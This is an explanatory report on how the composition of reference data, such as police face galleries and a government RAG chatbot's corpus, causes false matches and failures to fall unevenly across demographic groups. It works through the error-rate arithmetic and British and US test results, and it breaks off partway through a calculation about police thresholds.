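# How the composition of reference data hides subgroup failures in deployed AI systems

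## What is reference data, and how can a good average hide a bad result for some people?

Reference data is the stored collection that an AI system searches while it is in use. A face recognition system compares a photograph with a gallery of known faces. A chatbot built on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) looks up passages in its corpus, a collection of documents, and uses them to write its answer. In both systems a trained model does the comparing, but the result also depends on who or what is in the collection. If a group makes up an outsized share of the collection or hardly appears in it, the system can fail that group while working well for nearly everyone else, and its overall accuracy will barely change.

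### How a face search works

A search starts from a probe, which is a photograph or video frame of an unknown person. Software finds the face in it, and a neural network converts the face into a list of numbers called a template. The network is trained to produce similar templates for photographs of the same person and dissimilar templates for photographs of different people. The gallery holds templates that the same network made from the reference photographs. The system compares the probe's template with those in the gallery, gives each a similarity score, and returns the highest-scoring photographs as a ranked candidate list.

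The number of candidates a search returns depends largely on the face-match threshold, the score above which the system reports two faces as a possible match. In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) gives the example of a search that yields eight candidates, with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. An investigator who uses no threshold may look at all eight. A threshold of 3.0 leaves only the top candidate and narrowly excludes the second, which scored 2.998. The system's owner sets the threshold, which Grother treats as a matter of policy.

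After a crime, British police can use such searches to compare a still from a security camera or a phone with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on that system reports around 25,000 searches a month. Police also use such searches on the street, where cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, a gallery of people the police are looking for, and alert nearby officers to a possible match, according to the parliamentary research office POST.

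### How a RAG system works

In May 2026 the British government added a RAG chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, to its official app. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) presents it as a way to ask a question instead of searching 80,000 pages of guidance.

DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the science ministry's official record of the system, describes the version on trial in October 2025. Before anyone asks a question, staff at the Government Digital Service (GDS) filter more than 700,000 web pages. They remove whole types of document that are likely to contain personal data, along with some content unsuited to a chatbot, leaving about 100,000 pages. Software splits these at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

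The embedding model converts each question into numbers in the same way, and the retriever (the search component) fetches the passages whose numbers are closest. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a re-ranking step that then moves more current and relevant kinds of page up the list. The language model receives the question, the fetched passages and an instruction to answer only from those passages. A further check screens the draft answer before the user sees it.

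In a RAG system, the question corresponds to the probe and the corpus to the gallery. A face search returns the stored items themselves, but a RAG system passes them to a model that writes new text, so the user may see a fluent answer even when the retriever has fetched the wrong pages. The Government Digital Service says a language model can give accurate answers only if it has the right information to work with.

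### Training, reference and test data

Training data shapes the model before anyone installs it. Reference data is what the installed system searches. Test data is what an evaluator uses to measure how often the system is right. Different organisations often control these three kinds of data. For the police database, the company Cognitec trained the algorithm and police forces supply the gallery, while the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the independent test. For GOV.UK Chat, Anthropic trained the language model and Amazon trained the embedding model, while GDS both chooses the corpus and compiles the test questions.

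A vendor controls only part of the system. Cognitec (2025) announced that it had extended its training database to reduce demographic differences, but it does not decide whose photograph goes into the police gallery. Two of Grother's conditions for a face search to succeed every time are outside the model: the person must be in the gallery, and the photograph there must not be too old.

Each item of reference data also has a provenance, meaning its source, date, quality and the reason someone included it. People are in the police gallery because officers once detained them. A page is in the GOV.UK Chat corpus because it passed a filter meant mainly to protect privacy. Neither reason has much to do with serving every group of users equally well.

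Operators usually keep changing the reference data after the test. GOV.UK Chat's index, for example, takes in pages as they are published or updated, so the corpus changes daily. Even on the day of the test, the collection may differ from the one in service. The National Physical Laboratory tested Cognitec's algorithm on a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs, with about 30,000 in each of six groups (women and men of Asian, Black and White ethnicity). Equal groups make the comparison fair, but the working gallery is about a hundred times larger, and there is no reason to expect equal groups among people the police have detained. The laboratory notes that the make-up of the reference database can affect how false positive rates differ between groups.

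Operators do not always write down what is in the collection, either. In the form behind DSIT's record, the entry for GOV.UK Chat under "Data completeness and representativeness" is "N/A". GDS trains no model and may have thought the field was about training data, though the same part of the form describes the corpus.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

A search is mated if the person in the probe is in the gallery and non-mated if not. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of mated searches that return the right person. A non-mated search should return an empty list. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of non-mated searches that return at least one candidate above the threshold. Selectivity is the average number of wrong candidates returned per non-mated search.

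The false match rate (FMR) is the share of one-to-one comparisons of two different people that the system wrongly calls a match. One search involves as many comparisons as the gallery has photographs, so the chance of a false match grows with the size of the gallery. According to NIST, the US standards institute, FPIR is roughly FMR times the size of the gallery if the FMR is the same for all groups and the result is small. At one false match per million comparisons, a gallery of 10,000 photographs produces a wrong candidate in about 1% of non-mated searches.

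Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers 3,513 mated and 3,914 non-mated searches, mostly with good photographs. The algorithm made no errors at thresholds between 3052 and 3981. Outside that range, it made one kind of error or the other. The first three columns below are the laboratory's results, and the last two are calculated from them.

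| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR | Share of searches right if 90% are mated | Share of searches right if 10% are mated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 100% | 10% | 99% | 91% |
| 3500 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 8640 | 90% | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A system with 99% "accuracy" can therefore wrongly return someone in a tenth of searches for people who are not in its database, or miss a tenth of the people it should find.

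Published figures often cover only one kind of error. The Home Office reports that the algorithm police now use returns a match in over 99% of searches where the gallery holds the right person. It adds in the same summary that, in limited circumstances, the algorithm is more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups in its results. Those errors are false positives, which the 99% figure doesn't measure.

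The figure usually reported for live facial recognition is the false alert rate, which POST gives as 0.0003% for the Metropolitan Police in 2024–25. That is ten false alerts divided by more than three million faces scanned. As a share of the 2,077 alerts that officers received, the same ten come to about 0.5%. Neither rate counts wanted people who walked past without triggering an alert. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) describes a trial on London's railways in which police scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. A system that never raised an alert would have had no false matches either, so a low false-match count does not show that a system finds the people police are looking for.

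RAG systems can make similar versions of both errors. *RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) defines what a robust system should do when the language model does not know the answer on its own. If the fetched text contains the answer, the system should give it; otherwise it should say that the information is not available. A system can therefore fail by missing an answer in the fetched text or by inventing one when the text has none.

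After pilots with more than 10,000 users, the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reported 90% accuracy across all topics and an 88% answer rate for questions within the chatbot's scope. If the 90% counts only answered questions, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer. Neither figure is broken down by user group.

### The arithmetic of averages

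Even a single, well-defined rate is an average over people. Let w be a group's share of the cases and a the accuracy for that group. Overall accuracy A is then the sum of each share times its accuracy:

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Suppose a system is right 99.5% of the time for 95% of its users and 70% of the time for the remaining 5%:

0.95 × 99.5% + 0.05 × 70% = 94.5% + 3.5% = 98.0%

If 20,000 users ask one question each, the 19,000 in the large group get 95 failures and the 1,000 in the small group get 300. This means 5% of the users get about three quarters of the failures. The same system would score about 84.8% on a test with equal numbers from both groups, so the overall score depends heavily on whom the evaluator includes.

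The formula also gives the lowest accuracy a small group can have for a given average. This minimum occurs when the system is right about everyone else, and it equals (A − (1 − w)) / w. If overall accuracy is 98% and the group makes up 5% of the data, the group's accuracy could be as low as 60%. If the group makes up 2%, the system could be wrong about every member and still score 98%. A decline is also hard to spot, because a drop of ten percentage points for a group that makes up 5% of the data lowers overall accuracy by only half a point.

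Reference data affects the group accuracies in this sum. A group that makes up a large part of a gallery can have more false matches (the watchlist imbalance effect), and a group whose questions the corpus seldom covers gets fewer right answers, even though everyone uses the same model.

An average error rate can hide an uneven split between groups. Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false facial recognition alerts involved Black people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten cases are few, and what they show also depends on how many of the people who walked past the cameras were Black.

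### Earlier work on subgroup failures

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. They assembled photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from three African and three European countries, so that darker- and lighter-skinned women and men each had a sizeable share. Overall error rates ranged from 6.3% to 12.1%, but error rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8% to 34.7%, while those for lighter-skinned men never exceeded 0.8%. Microsoft's program had the 6.3% overall error rate. With the same error rate for each group, its overall error would have been about 2.2% on a test set with the make-up of IJB-A, a US government benchmark in which darker-skinned women were 4.4% of the subjects.

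*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem for groups that nobody had labelled. Hidden stratification means that a category contains unrecognised subsets of cases, on which a model may do much worse than its average. One example is a model that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. It scored 0.87 on the AUC scale, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert as treatment. The model scored 0.94 when a drain was in the picture and 0.77 when there was none. Four fifths of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the average mostly reflected patients already under treatment and hid the model's worse performance on untreated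 patients, who were in more danger.

According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), splitting results by recorded attributes has since become the standard approach in the field, but it cannot catch differences missing from the records. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise warns that the failures that matter to patients do not always match the attributes available to developers.

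These studies looked for causes mostly in training and test data. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the training data held too few faces like the ones the programs got wrong, and they criticised benchmarks made up mostly of lighter-skinned people. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues pointed to rare subtypes, poor labels and misleading cues such as the drain. The studies had no reference data to examine, because a gender classifier or an X-ray model of this kind does not search a collection when it runs.

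## How does the make-up of a gallery decide who is falsely matched?

In a face search, each person in the gallery is another chance for a false match. That chance is much higher when the person in the gallery is of the same sex, race and age as the person being searched for. Someone from a group that makes up most of the gallery therefore faces more false matches than someone from a group that is rare in it, even if the algorithm's one-to-one error rates are the same for both groups. Researchers have calculated the size of this watchlist imbalance effect and checked the result against real photographs.

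### From one comparison to a whole search

The chance that a comparison of two different people correctly produces no match is 1 − FMR. A non-mated search of a gallery of N people involves N of these comparisons and returns an empty list only if every one is correct. If the comparisons are independent, their probabilities multiply, and the chance of an empty list is (1 − FMR)^N. Subtracting this from 1 gives FPIR, the chance of at least one false match:

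FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 100,000 and a gallery of N = 10,000 people, the false positive identification rate (FPIR), given by the formula 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, is 9.5%. The approximation FMR × N gives 10%, which is close, but it is much too high for larger galleries. With 100,000 people, the approximation gives 100%, while the formula gives 63%.

The formula treats the N comparisons in a search as independent, which is a simplification because they all involve the same probe. Some faces resemble many others, and a search for one of them may return several false matches. The false matches then occur in fewer searches than the formula predicts. If searches return an average of two false matches each, the formula gives an FPIR of 86%, but FPIR is only 49% if half of the probes produce all the false matches. The difference is small at low rates. With an average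 of 0.1 false matches per search, the same split lowers FPIR from 9.5% to 9.1%. Selectivity, the average number of wrong candidates per search, does not depend on independence, because averages add whether or not the events are related.

The formula also uses a single false match rate (FMR) for every comparison. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021) point out in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* that it does not apply to a gallery of several groups if the rate differs between them.

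### Why false matches concentrate within a group

Features linked to sex and race help a face recognition network learn to tell people apart, because many pairs of people in a varied population differ in sex or race. Two strangers who share these features tend to have more similar templates and so get a higher score.

*Quantifying Race and Gender Effects in Face versus Iris Algorithms* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "broad homogeneity" for a face recognition algorithm's tendency to give higher similarity scores to different people who share a sex or race. Howard, Sirotin and Vemury had found this pattern in one commercial algorithm in 2019, and the later study tested five more. It used 1,205 face photographs of 333 volunteers to compare pairs of different people who shared a sex, a race, both or neither. For each volunteer, the researchers recorded the 99th percentile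 of the scores against other people, a level that only the highest 1% of those scores exceeded. In all five algorithms, this level was higher when the people compared shared more of these traits. A commercial iris recognition algorithm showed no such pattern for the same volunteers.

The researchers also estimated that clustering by race and sex accounted for about 10% of the variation in the face scores. When they removed the components of the scores that clustered this way, scores for strangers from the same group became more like scores for strangers from different groups. Scores for true matches also moved closer to scores for strangers, which reduced accuracy somewhat, but the best algorithm still separated matches from strangers better than any of the others had before the removal. Face recognition may therefore not need these features to work well, although the researchers only adjusted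 existing scores and did not test a new algorithm.

In a US Department of Homeland Security study of a leading commercial algorithm, strangers of the same age, sex and race were falsely matched about 100 times as often as strangers paired at random (cited in Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*).

Developers had not seen the increase in false matches between people of the same race and sex as a problem. According to *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020), the increase usually doesn't push one-to-one error rates beyond what most applications can accept. However, searching a large gallery multiplies the increase. Howard and colleagues give the example of a most-wanted list of mainly men, where a search is more likely to misidentify an innocent man than an innocent woman, solely because of his male features.

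### Adding groups to the formula

Suppose the gallery contains N_x people from the same group as the probe, group x, and N_y people from another group, y. FMR(x,x) is the false match rate between two people in group x, and FMR(x,y) is the rate between someone in x and someone in y. An empty list now requires every comparison within the group and every comparison across groups to be correct, so Drozdowski and colleagues multiply the two probabilities:

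FPIR(x) = 1 − (1 − FMR(x,x))^N_x × (1 − FMR(x,y))^N_y

Each further group adds another factor. The formula still treats all the comparisons as independent.

Suppose the FMR is 1 in 100,000 within each of two groups, A and B, and 1 in 1,000,000 across them. If a gallery of 10,000 people has 9,000 from A and 1,000 from B, a probe from A has an FPIR of 1 − 0.99999^9,000 × 0.999999^1,000, or 8.7%. A probe from B has an FPIR of 1.9%, because the exponents are swapped.

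| Gallery | FPIR for group A | FPIR for group B | Overall FPIR if 10% of probes are from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% A, 50% B | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 90% A, 10% B | 8.7% | 1.9% | 2.6% |

The one-to-one error rates are equal throughout, so testing the algorithm alone would show no difference between the groups. Moving from the first gallery to the second raises A's false positive rate by more than half and cuts B's by almost two thirds. Because most searches are for people from B, the overall rate falls from 5.4% to 2.6%. An operator who watched only the overall rate would conclude that the second gallery was better, even though people from A would account for a tenth of the searches but a third of the false positives.

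The overall rate also depends on whom the operator searches for. If 90% of the probes came from group A, the overall rate would be 8.0% with the same algorithm and gallery. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* accounts for this by multiplying each group's FPIR by its number of searches. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) notes that any match returned by a non-mated search, one for a person who is not in the gallery, is wrong. More of these searches therefore give a group more false positives, even if its FPIR stays the same.

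FPIR measures the risk to the person in the probe, but a false match also involves a person in the gallery. With a street watchlist, officers may stop the passer-by. In a search of custody photographs, suspicion may fall on the person in the gallery, whose risk depends on which groups the probes come from. Suppose police run 10,000 non-mated searches on the gallery that is 90% A, and 10% of the probes are from A. On average, each person from A in the gallery will be falsely matched 0.019 times and each person from B 0.091 times. Group B has the lower FPIR, but its members in the gallery are more likely to be returned as wrong candidates.

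### Testing the formula on real photographs

Drozdowski and colleagues tested the formula on MORPH, an academic collection of face photographs originally meant for research on ageing. They kept photographs that roughly met the requirements for passport pictures and removed twins, duplicates and mislabelled images, which left about 13,000 people. They ran ArcFace, an open-source face recognition system, on galleries with equal numbers of women and men and on galleries in which one sex made up 75% or 90%.

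In one-to-one comparisons, the false match rate was almost four times higher between two women than between two men. Women also had the higher false positive identification rate (FPIR) when the gallery was balanced, and a mostly female gallery widened the gap. The two groups' FPIRs were nearly the same when the gallery was 75% men. When it was 90% men, men had the higher FPIR, even though ArcFace was much better at telling men apart. According to the formula, the two rates cross when men make up about 82% of the gallery.

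The same researchers, Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch, presented a fuller version, *The Watchlist Imbalance Effect in Biometric Face Identification*, at a workshop of the computer vision conference ICCV. The paper gives false match rates of 0.414% for two women, 0.115% for two men and 0.031% for a woman and a man. It also reports the gap between the formula and the measured FPIR for galleries of 100 to 2,000 people. The table below uses these figures to calculate the rates for galleries of 1,000.

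| Women / men in gallery | Women: formula | Women: measured | Men: formula | Men: measured | Ratio of women's rate to men's: formula | Ratio: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 90% | 50% | 39% | 66% | 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 25% / 75% | 72% | 53% | 61% | 46% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 50% / 50% | 89% | 66% | 52% | 39% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 75% / 25% | 96% | 72% | 41% | 30% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 90% / 10% | 98% | 75% | 33% | 23% | 3.0 | 3.3 |

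The formula overestimates every rate in the table, probably because some faces attract many false matches while others attract none. It predicts the ratio between the sexes much better.

These rates are far higher than most operators could accept. The researchers chose a threshold that gave an overall FMR of 0.1%, which the EU border agency Frontex recommends for several uses. But Grother and colleagues calculate that a search of a million people needs an FMR of about 1 in 100 million to keep FPIR at 1%. Ratios can also mislead when rates are this high. As a gallery grows, both groups' rates approach 100% and the ratio approaches 1, so the system looks fairer even though almost every non-mated search returns a false match.

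The workshop paper repeated the experiment with skin tone. The false match rate was 0.166% between two dark-skinned people, 0.021% between two light-skinned people and 0.004% between a dark-skinned and a light-skinned person. Dark-skinned people had the higher FPIR in a balanced gallery. The gap was wider in a gallery of mostly dark-skinned people, but light-skinned people had the higher FPIR when they made up 90% of the gallery.

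Drozdowski and colleagues conclude that the formula predicts relative differences between groups very accurately, but their figures support this better for sex than for skin tone. In an evenly split gallery of 1,000, the formula predicts an FPIR 4.9 times as high for dark-skinned people as for light-skinned people. The measured rates work out at about 48% and 19%, a ratio of 2.5.

Light-skinned people were the only group with more false positives than the formula predicted. The researchers suggest that the group's low FMR or lookalikes may be the reason. Clustering of false matches on a few probes cannot explain the excess, because it can only lower FPIR. At the published rates, searching for a light-skinned probe in a gallery of 1,000 with 90% light-skinned people would produce an average of 0.19 false matches, but about 29% of these searches returned at least one. The false match rate in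 these searches must therefore have been higher than in the one-to-one test. To use the formula, an operator needs false match rates from pairs that resemble its own probes and gallery.

Both papers cover one algorithm, one collection of photographs and one threshold, and neither looks at sex and skin tone together. ArcFace dates from 2018, so its error rates are of historical interest. The reversal matters more because it comes from the arithmetic of the gallery and should appear in any algorithm that fits the formula.

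### How the choice of pairs changes a test

The false match rate in the formula depends on whom the evaluator compares. Random pairs of strangers often differ in sex or race, which makes them easy to tell apart. O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues (2011), in *Demographic Effects on Estimates of Automatic Face Recognition Performance*, measured how much such pairs make an algorithm look more accurate.

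The researchers combined the scores of three leading algorithms from a US government test in 2006. Their main data were 3,306 pairs of photographs of the same person and about 1.18 million pairs of strangers, at two levels of difficulty. They selected the pairs of strangers in four ways, each time setting the threshold so that 1 in 1,000 of the selected pairs falsely matched. They then counted how many of the same-person pairs the system recognised.

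| Pairs of strangers | True pairs recognised, moderately difficult photographs | True pairs recognised, difficult photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Any sex and race | 79% | 15% |
| Same sex | 74% | 12% |
| Same race | 74% | 11% |
| Same sex and race | 69% | 8% |

The true pairs were the same in every row. When the strangers were more alike, keeping the false match rate at 1 in 1,000 required a higher threshold, which excluded more true pairs. The researchers found the same pattern in a second collection of photographs. An operator who sets a threshold using random pairs should therefore expect a higher false match rate than in the test if the people in the gallery resemble those in the probes.

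In another experiment, O'Toole and colleagues took the true pairs from one race and the pairs of strangers from another. With moderately difficult photographs, the system recognised 66% of true pairs of White people when the strangers were White, but 49% when the strangers were East Asian. For true pairs of East Asian people, the rate was 70% with East Asian strangers and 85% with White strangers. In this system, a threshold that kept false matches between East Asian strangers at 1 in 1,000 rejected many true pairs.

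Adding diversity had no consistent effect either. When the researchers started with White strangers and added East Asian pairs, up to 13% of the total, recognition of White people steadily fell. When they started with East Asian strangers and added White pairs, recognition of East Asian people rose. These algorithms are 20 years old, and a current system may treat the two groups quite differently. But evaluators still have to choose pairs of strangers, and a false match rate means little unless they describe those people.

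### Changing the gallery or the threshold

As possible remedies, Drozdowski and colleagues suggest balancing the gallery with synthetic faces and adjusting the threshold to the groups that the system is comparing, but they did not test either one.

Adding faces to balance a gallery can equalize the groups' error rates by raising both. In the worked example, an operator could balance the gallery of 9,000 people from A and 1,000 from B by adding 8,000 synthetic faces from B. By the formula, both groups would then have an FPIR of 9.4%, which is five times B's original rate and slightly above A's. If the system ignored matches with the synthetic faces, adding them would change nothing. Removing 8,000 people from A instead would lower both rates to 1.1%, but the system could no longer find those people.

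Raising the threshold for everyone would make the system miss some true matches in both groups, as Grother and colleagues explain. Separate thresholds could reduce this loss, but the system would need to know each person's group. Grother and colleagues discount the idea for one-to-one identity checks because the operator would have to work out and maintain a threshold for each group, and impostors could seek out stolen documents from a group with a low threshold.

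### Searches of galleries mixed by race and sex

The worked example keeps the algorithm's error rates equal and changes the gallery. Grother and colleagues did roughly the opposite in their 2019 tests for NIST. They created three galleries of US police mugshots, each with equal numbers from two groups, and compared how different algorithms performed. NIST's *Identification error characteristics by race and sex* (2019) gives the design:

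| Gallery | Number of people | Non-mated searches |
|---|---|---|
| Black men and White men | 800,000 of each | 100,000 for each group |
| White women and White men | 800,000 of each | 100,000 for each group |
| Black women and Black men | 500,000 of each | 100,000 for each group |

Everyone in the galleries was between about 20 and 40 years old. For each algorithm, the researchers set thresholds that gave White men a chosen FPIR and then applied the same thresholds to the other groups.

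With many algorithms, FPIR was about ten times higher for Black women than for Black men. The gallery contained equal numbers of both, so an imbalance between the sexes cannot explain the difference. The most likely cause is a higher false match rate between two Black women, which these researchers also found in one-to-one tests.

The make-up of a working gallery could narrow or widen such a gap. In NIST's larger mugshot tests, men outnumbered women by almost three to one in the non-mated searches. If the gallery had the same proportions, and false matches between women and men were rare enough to ignore, a tenfold gap would shrink to about three and a half times. NIST says it did not design these experiments to mimic any specific operation.

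The larger tests used galleries of 1.6 million and 12 million people without adjusting the mix of groups. NIST's *Candidate list score magnitudes by sex and race* (2019) reports the median score at each place on the candidate list. With many algorithms, the scores in non-mated searches differed by race and sex. But false positives depend on the highest scores, so the medians do not measure how often searches for each group produced one. The test also included only 1,244 non-mated searches for Asian women, compared with 158,845 for White men.

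### Algorithms that depart from the formula

The formula describes algorithms that carry out a search as N separate comparisons. NIST says that most work this way but a significant minority do not. In the 2019 tests, Grother and colleagues found that FPIR hardly changed with gallery size for algorithms from Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks. For some algorithms, including Idemia's, they could not detect a difference in false positives between groups.

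These algorithms stabilise the highest scores that strangers receive. They can do this because a search, unlike a one-to-one comparison, scores the probe against many people. One way is to normalise the scores. If a probe scores unusually high against much of the gallery, the algorithm lowers all of that probe's scores. A candidate then has to stand out from the rest of the gallery to pass the threshold, so sharing the probe's sex and race helps less.

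An operator cannot calculate the FPIR of such an algorithm from one-to-one error rates and has to measure it by running searches. Normalisation could also weaken the watchlist imbalance effect, but the 2019 tests do not show whether it does. False positive rates were similar across groups in evenly split galleries, and Idemia's median scores were also similar across groups in unadjusted galleries, but NIST did not vary the galleries' demographic proportions to see whether the rates stayed the same.

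Some algorithms speed up a search by dividing the gallery into parts and skipping most of the comparisons. Grother and colleagues do not expect this to reduce false positives, because the algorithms still look for the most similar faces. Drozdowski and colleagues expect the imbalance effect to persist even if a system first sorts the gallery by demographic group.

Normalisation also does not change FPIR when an investigator uses no threshold and always receives a fixed number of candidates, such as 50. Every search for a person who is not in the gallery then returns wrong candidates, whatever the person's group, and the outcome depends on the human reviewer.

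Tests from 2025 or 2026 that vary the mix of groups in a gallery are hard to find, but research on gallery size is more common. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews several studies, including one with galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people. The share of searches that ranked the right person first fell by a roughly constant amount each time the gallery grew by the same factor. Another study found that the scores of strangers rise as a gallery grows, while the scores of true matches hardly change, because a larger gallery is more likely to contain a strong lookalike. The same reasoning applies to a group whose numbers in the gallery increase, but the size of the effect on algorithms now in use has yet to be measured.

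## What have tests of police face recognition shown?

Tests of two algorithms for searching British police photographs show that a search using a good photograph of someone in the database almost always ranks that person first, whatever their sex or ethnicity. Results differ between groups mainly when the person searched for is not in the database. The size of the difference depends on the algorithm and on the threshold, which the police choose.

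### The Cognitec test

The National Physical Laboratory tested the Cognitec algorithm used on the Police National Database with photographs of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76. Most were actors and extras, and some were police cadets under 18. They included 60 Black women, 51 Black men, 82 White women and 86 White men. Each volunteer posed for a custody-style photograph and for pictures taken with a smartphone and a digital camera, and all but one supplied a selfie. The laboratory reused the photographs from its 2023 study of NEC's NeoFace, another police algorithm.

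The evenly split gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs showed only about 116,000 people, because some had been in custody more than once.

With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches and second in two. The software could not process the photograph in the remaining search. Judged on these searches alone, the algorithm is almost perfect for every group. The table adds the laboratory's results with a threshold, for both mated and non-mated searches.

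| | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPIR, everyone | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| FPIR, everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| FPIR, White people | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| FPIR, Asian people | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| FPIR, Black people | 0.0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
| FPIR, Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
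| FPIR, Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| FPIR, White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the system found 99% of the people who were in the gallery. Its false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of searches for people not in the gallery that returned a wrong candidate, was below 3% overall but 9.9% for Black women. The combined rate for Black people is lower because it averages the women's rate with the men's, which was 0.4%. Among Asian volunteers, the FPIR was 5.3% for men and 3.0% for women, but that difference was not statistically significant. The FPIR was also higher for younger people, at 5.2% for those aged 21 to 29 compared with 0.1% for those over 41.

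Lowering the threshold can appear to reduce or increase the disparity between groups, depending on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. When the threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.70, the ratio of Black women's FPIR to White women's falls from about 12 to about 5, but the difference between the two rates grows from 35 to 57 percentage points.

The 0.04% rate for White people is too uncertain to support a precise ratio. Its standard error is also 0.04%, as it would be if only one volunteer in the group had any false positives. One more White volunteer with a false match could have roughly halved the ratio between the rates for Black people (5.5%) and White people, which is about 140. The direction of the difference is much more certain. The laboratory found that the lower rate for White people was statistically significant, as was the gap between Black women and Black men. The gallery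 held equal numbers from each group, so an imbalance in the gallery cannot explain either result.

A threshold of 0.90 removed all the false positives in the test, but the groups then differed in how often the system found the right person (TPIR). The rate was 97.9% for Asian people, 91.3% for White people and 86.9% for Black people, and these differences were statistically significant. For Black men it was 83.0%. No threshold in the table gave every group both a low rate of false positives and an equal chance of being found, although 0.85 came fairly close.

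### The person in the probe and the people in the gallery

FPIR is reported by the demographic group of the person in the probe, but in a search of stored photographs the person who comes under suspicion is someone in the gallery. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also counted whose photographs the non-mated searches returned. Most of the candidates belonged to the same group as the person in the probe, so the mix of candidates depended on whom the police were looking for. The laboratory reweighted its probes in three ways: equal numbers from each group, the ethnic mix of the 2021 census, and the mix of people arrested in England and Wales. The table gives the make-up of the top-ranked candidates.

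| Mix of probes | Threshold | Searches returning anyone | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | None | 100% | 17% | 19% | 20% | 15% | 17% | 13% |
| Equal groups | 0.7 | 34% | 20% | 19% | 37% | 12% | 8% | 4% |
| Census | None | 100% | 11% | 12% | 5% | 5% | 36% | 30% |
| Census | 0.7 | 15% | 17% | 15% | 15% | 5% | 33% | 16% |
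| Arrests | None | 100% | 4% | 19% | 4% | 10% | 16% | 47% |
| Arrests | 0.7 | 13% | 4% | 27% | 9% | 16% | 14% | 29% |

The laboratory concludes that the mix of probes can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does. For example, at a threshold of 0.7, Black women make up 37% of the wrong candidates when the probes are evenly split, but 9% when the probes follow the arrest figures.

The algorithm still has a large effect. In the arrest figures that the laboratory used, about 1% of the people were Black women, 7% were Asian men and 69% were White men. When the probes follow those proportions and the threshold is 0.7, Black women make up 9% of the wrong candidates, Asian men 27% and White men 29%. The gallery holds the same number of photographs of each group, so a photograph of an Asian man is almost as likely to come up wrongly as one of a White man, even though police search for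 White men nearly ten times as often.

A threshold makes the mix of wrong candidates more uneven but reduces the number of people affected. When each group supplies the same number of probes, Black women make up 20% of the top wrong candidates without a threshold and 37% at a threshold of 0.7. But without a threshold, every non-mated search (one for a person who is not in the database) returns a candidate, while at 0.7 only 34% do. A Black woman is therefore the top wrong candidate in about 13% of all non-mated searches at 0.7, down from 20% without a threshold.

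These calculations vary the probes but keep the gallery evenly split. Searches of a working gallery with many more White men would return more of them as candidates. The risk for each photograph would change less, because the system compares it with the same probes regardless of what else is in the gallery. To estimate how many people from each group come under suspicion, police would need to know the make-up of both their searches and their gallery.

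### Raising and lowering the threshold

According to a written answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, Home Office ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024 from the laboratory's draft findings. The Home Office received the final report in April 2025, and the laboratory updated it for publication in October 2025.

In December 2025 the Guardian reported that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policy between forces, had raised the threshold to reduce the bias and then lowered it again. At the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

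That fall sounds like a heavy loss of leads, but the figures count potential matches, whether right or wrong. The laboratory's results show how a fall of this kind could come about. Let m be the share of searches that are mated. If a mated search counts only when it finds the right person, the share of searches that return a match is:

m × TPIR + (1 − m) × FPIR

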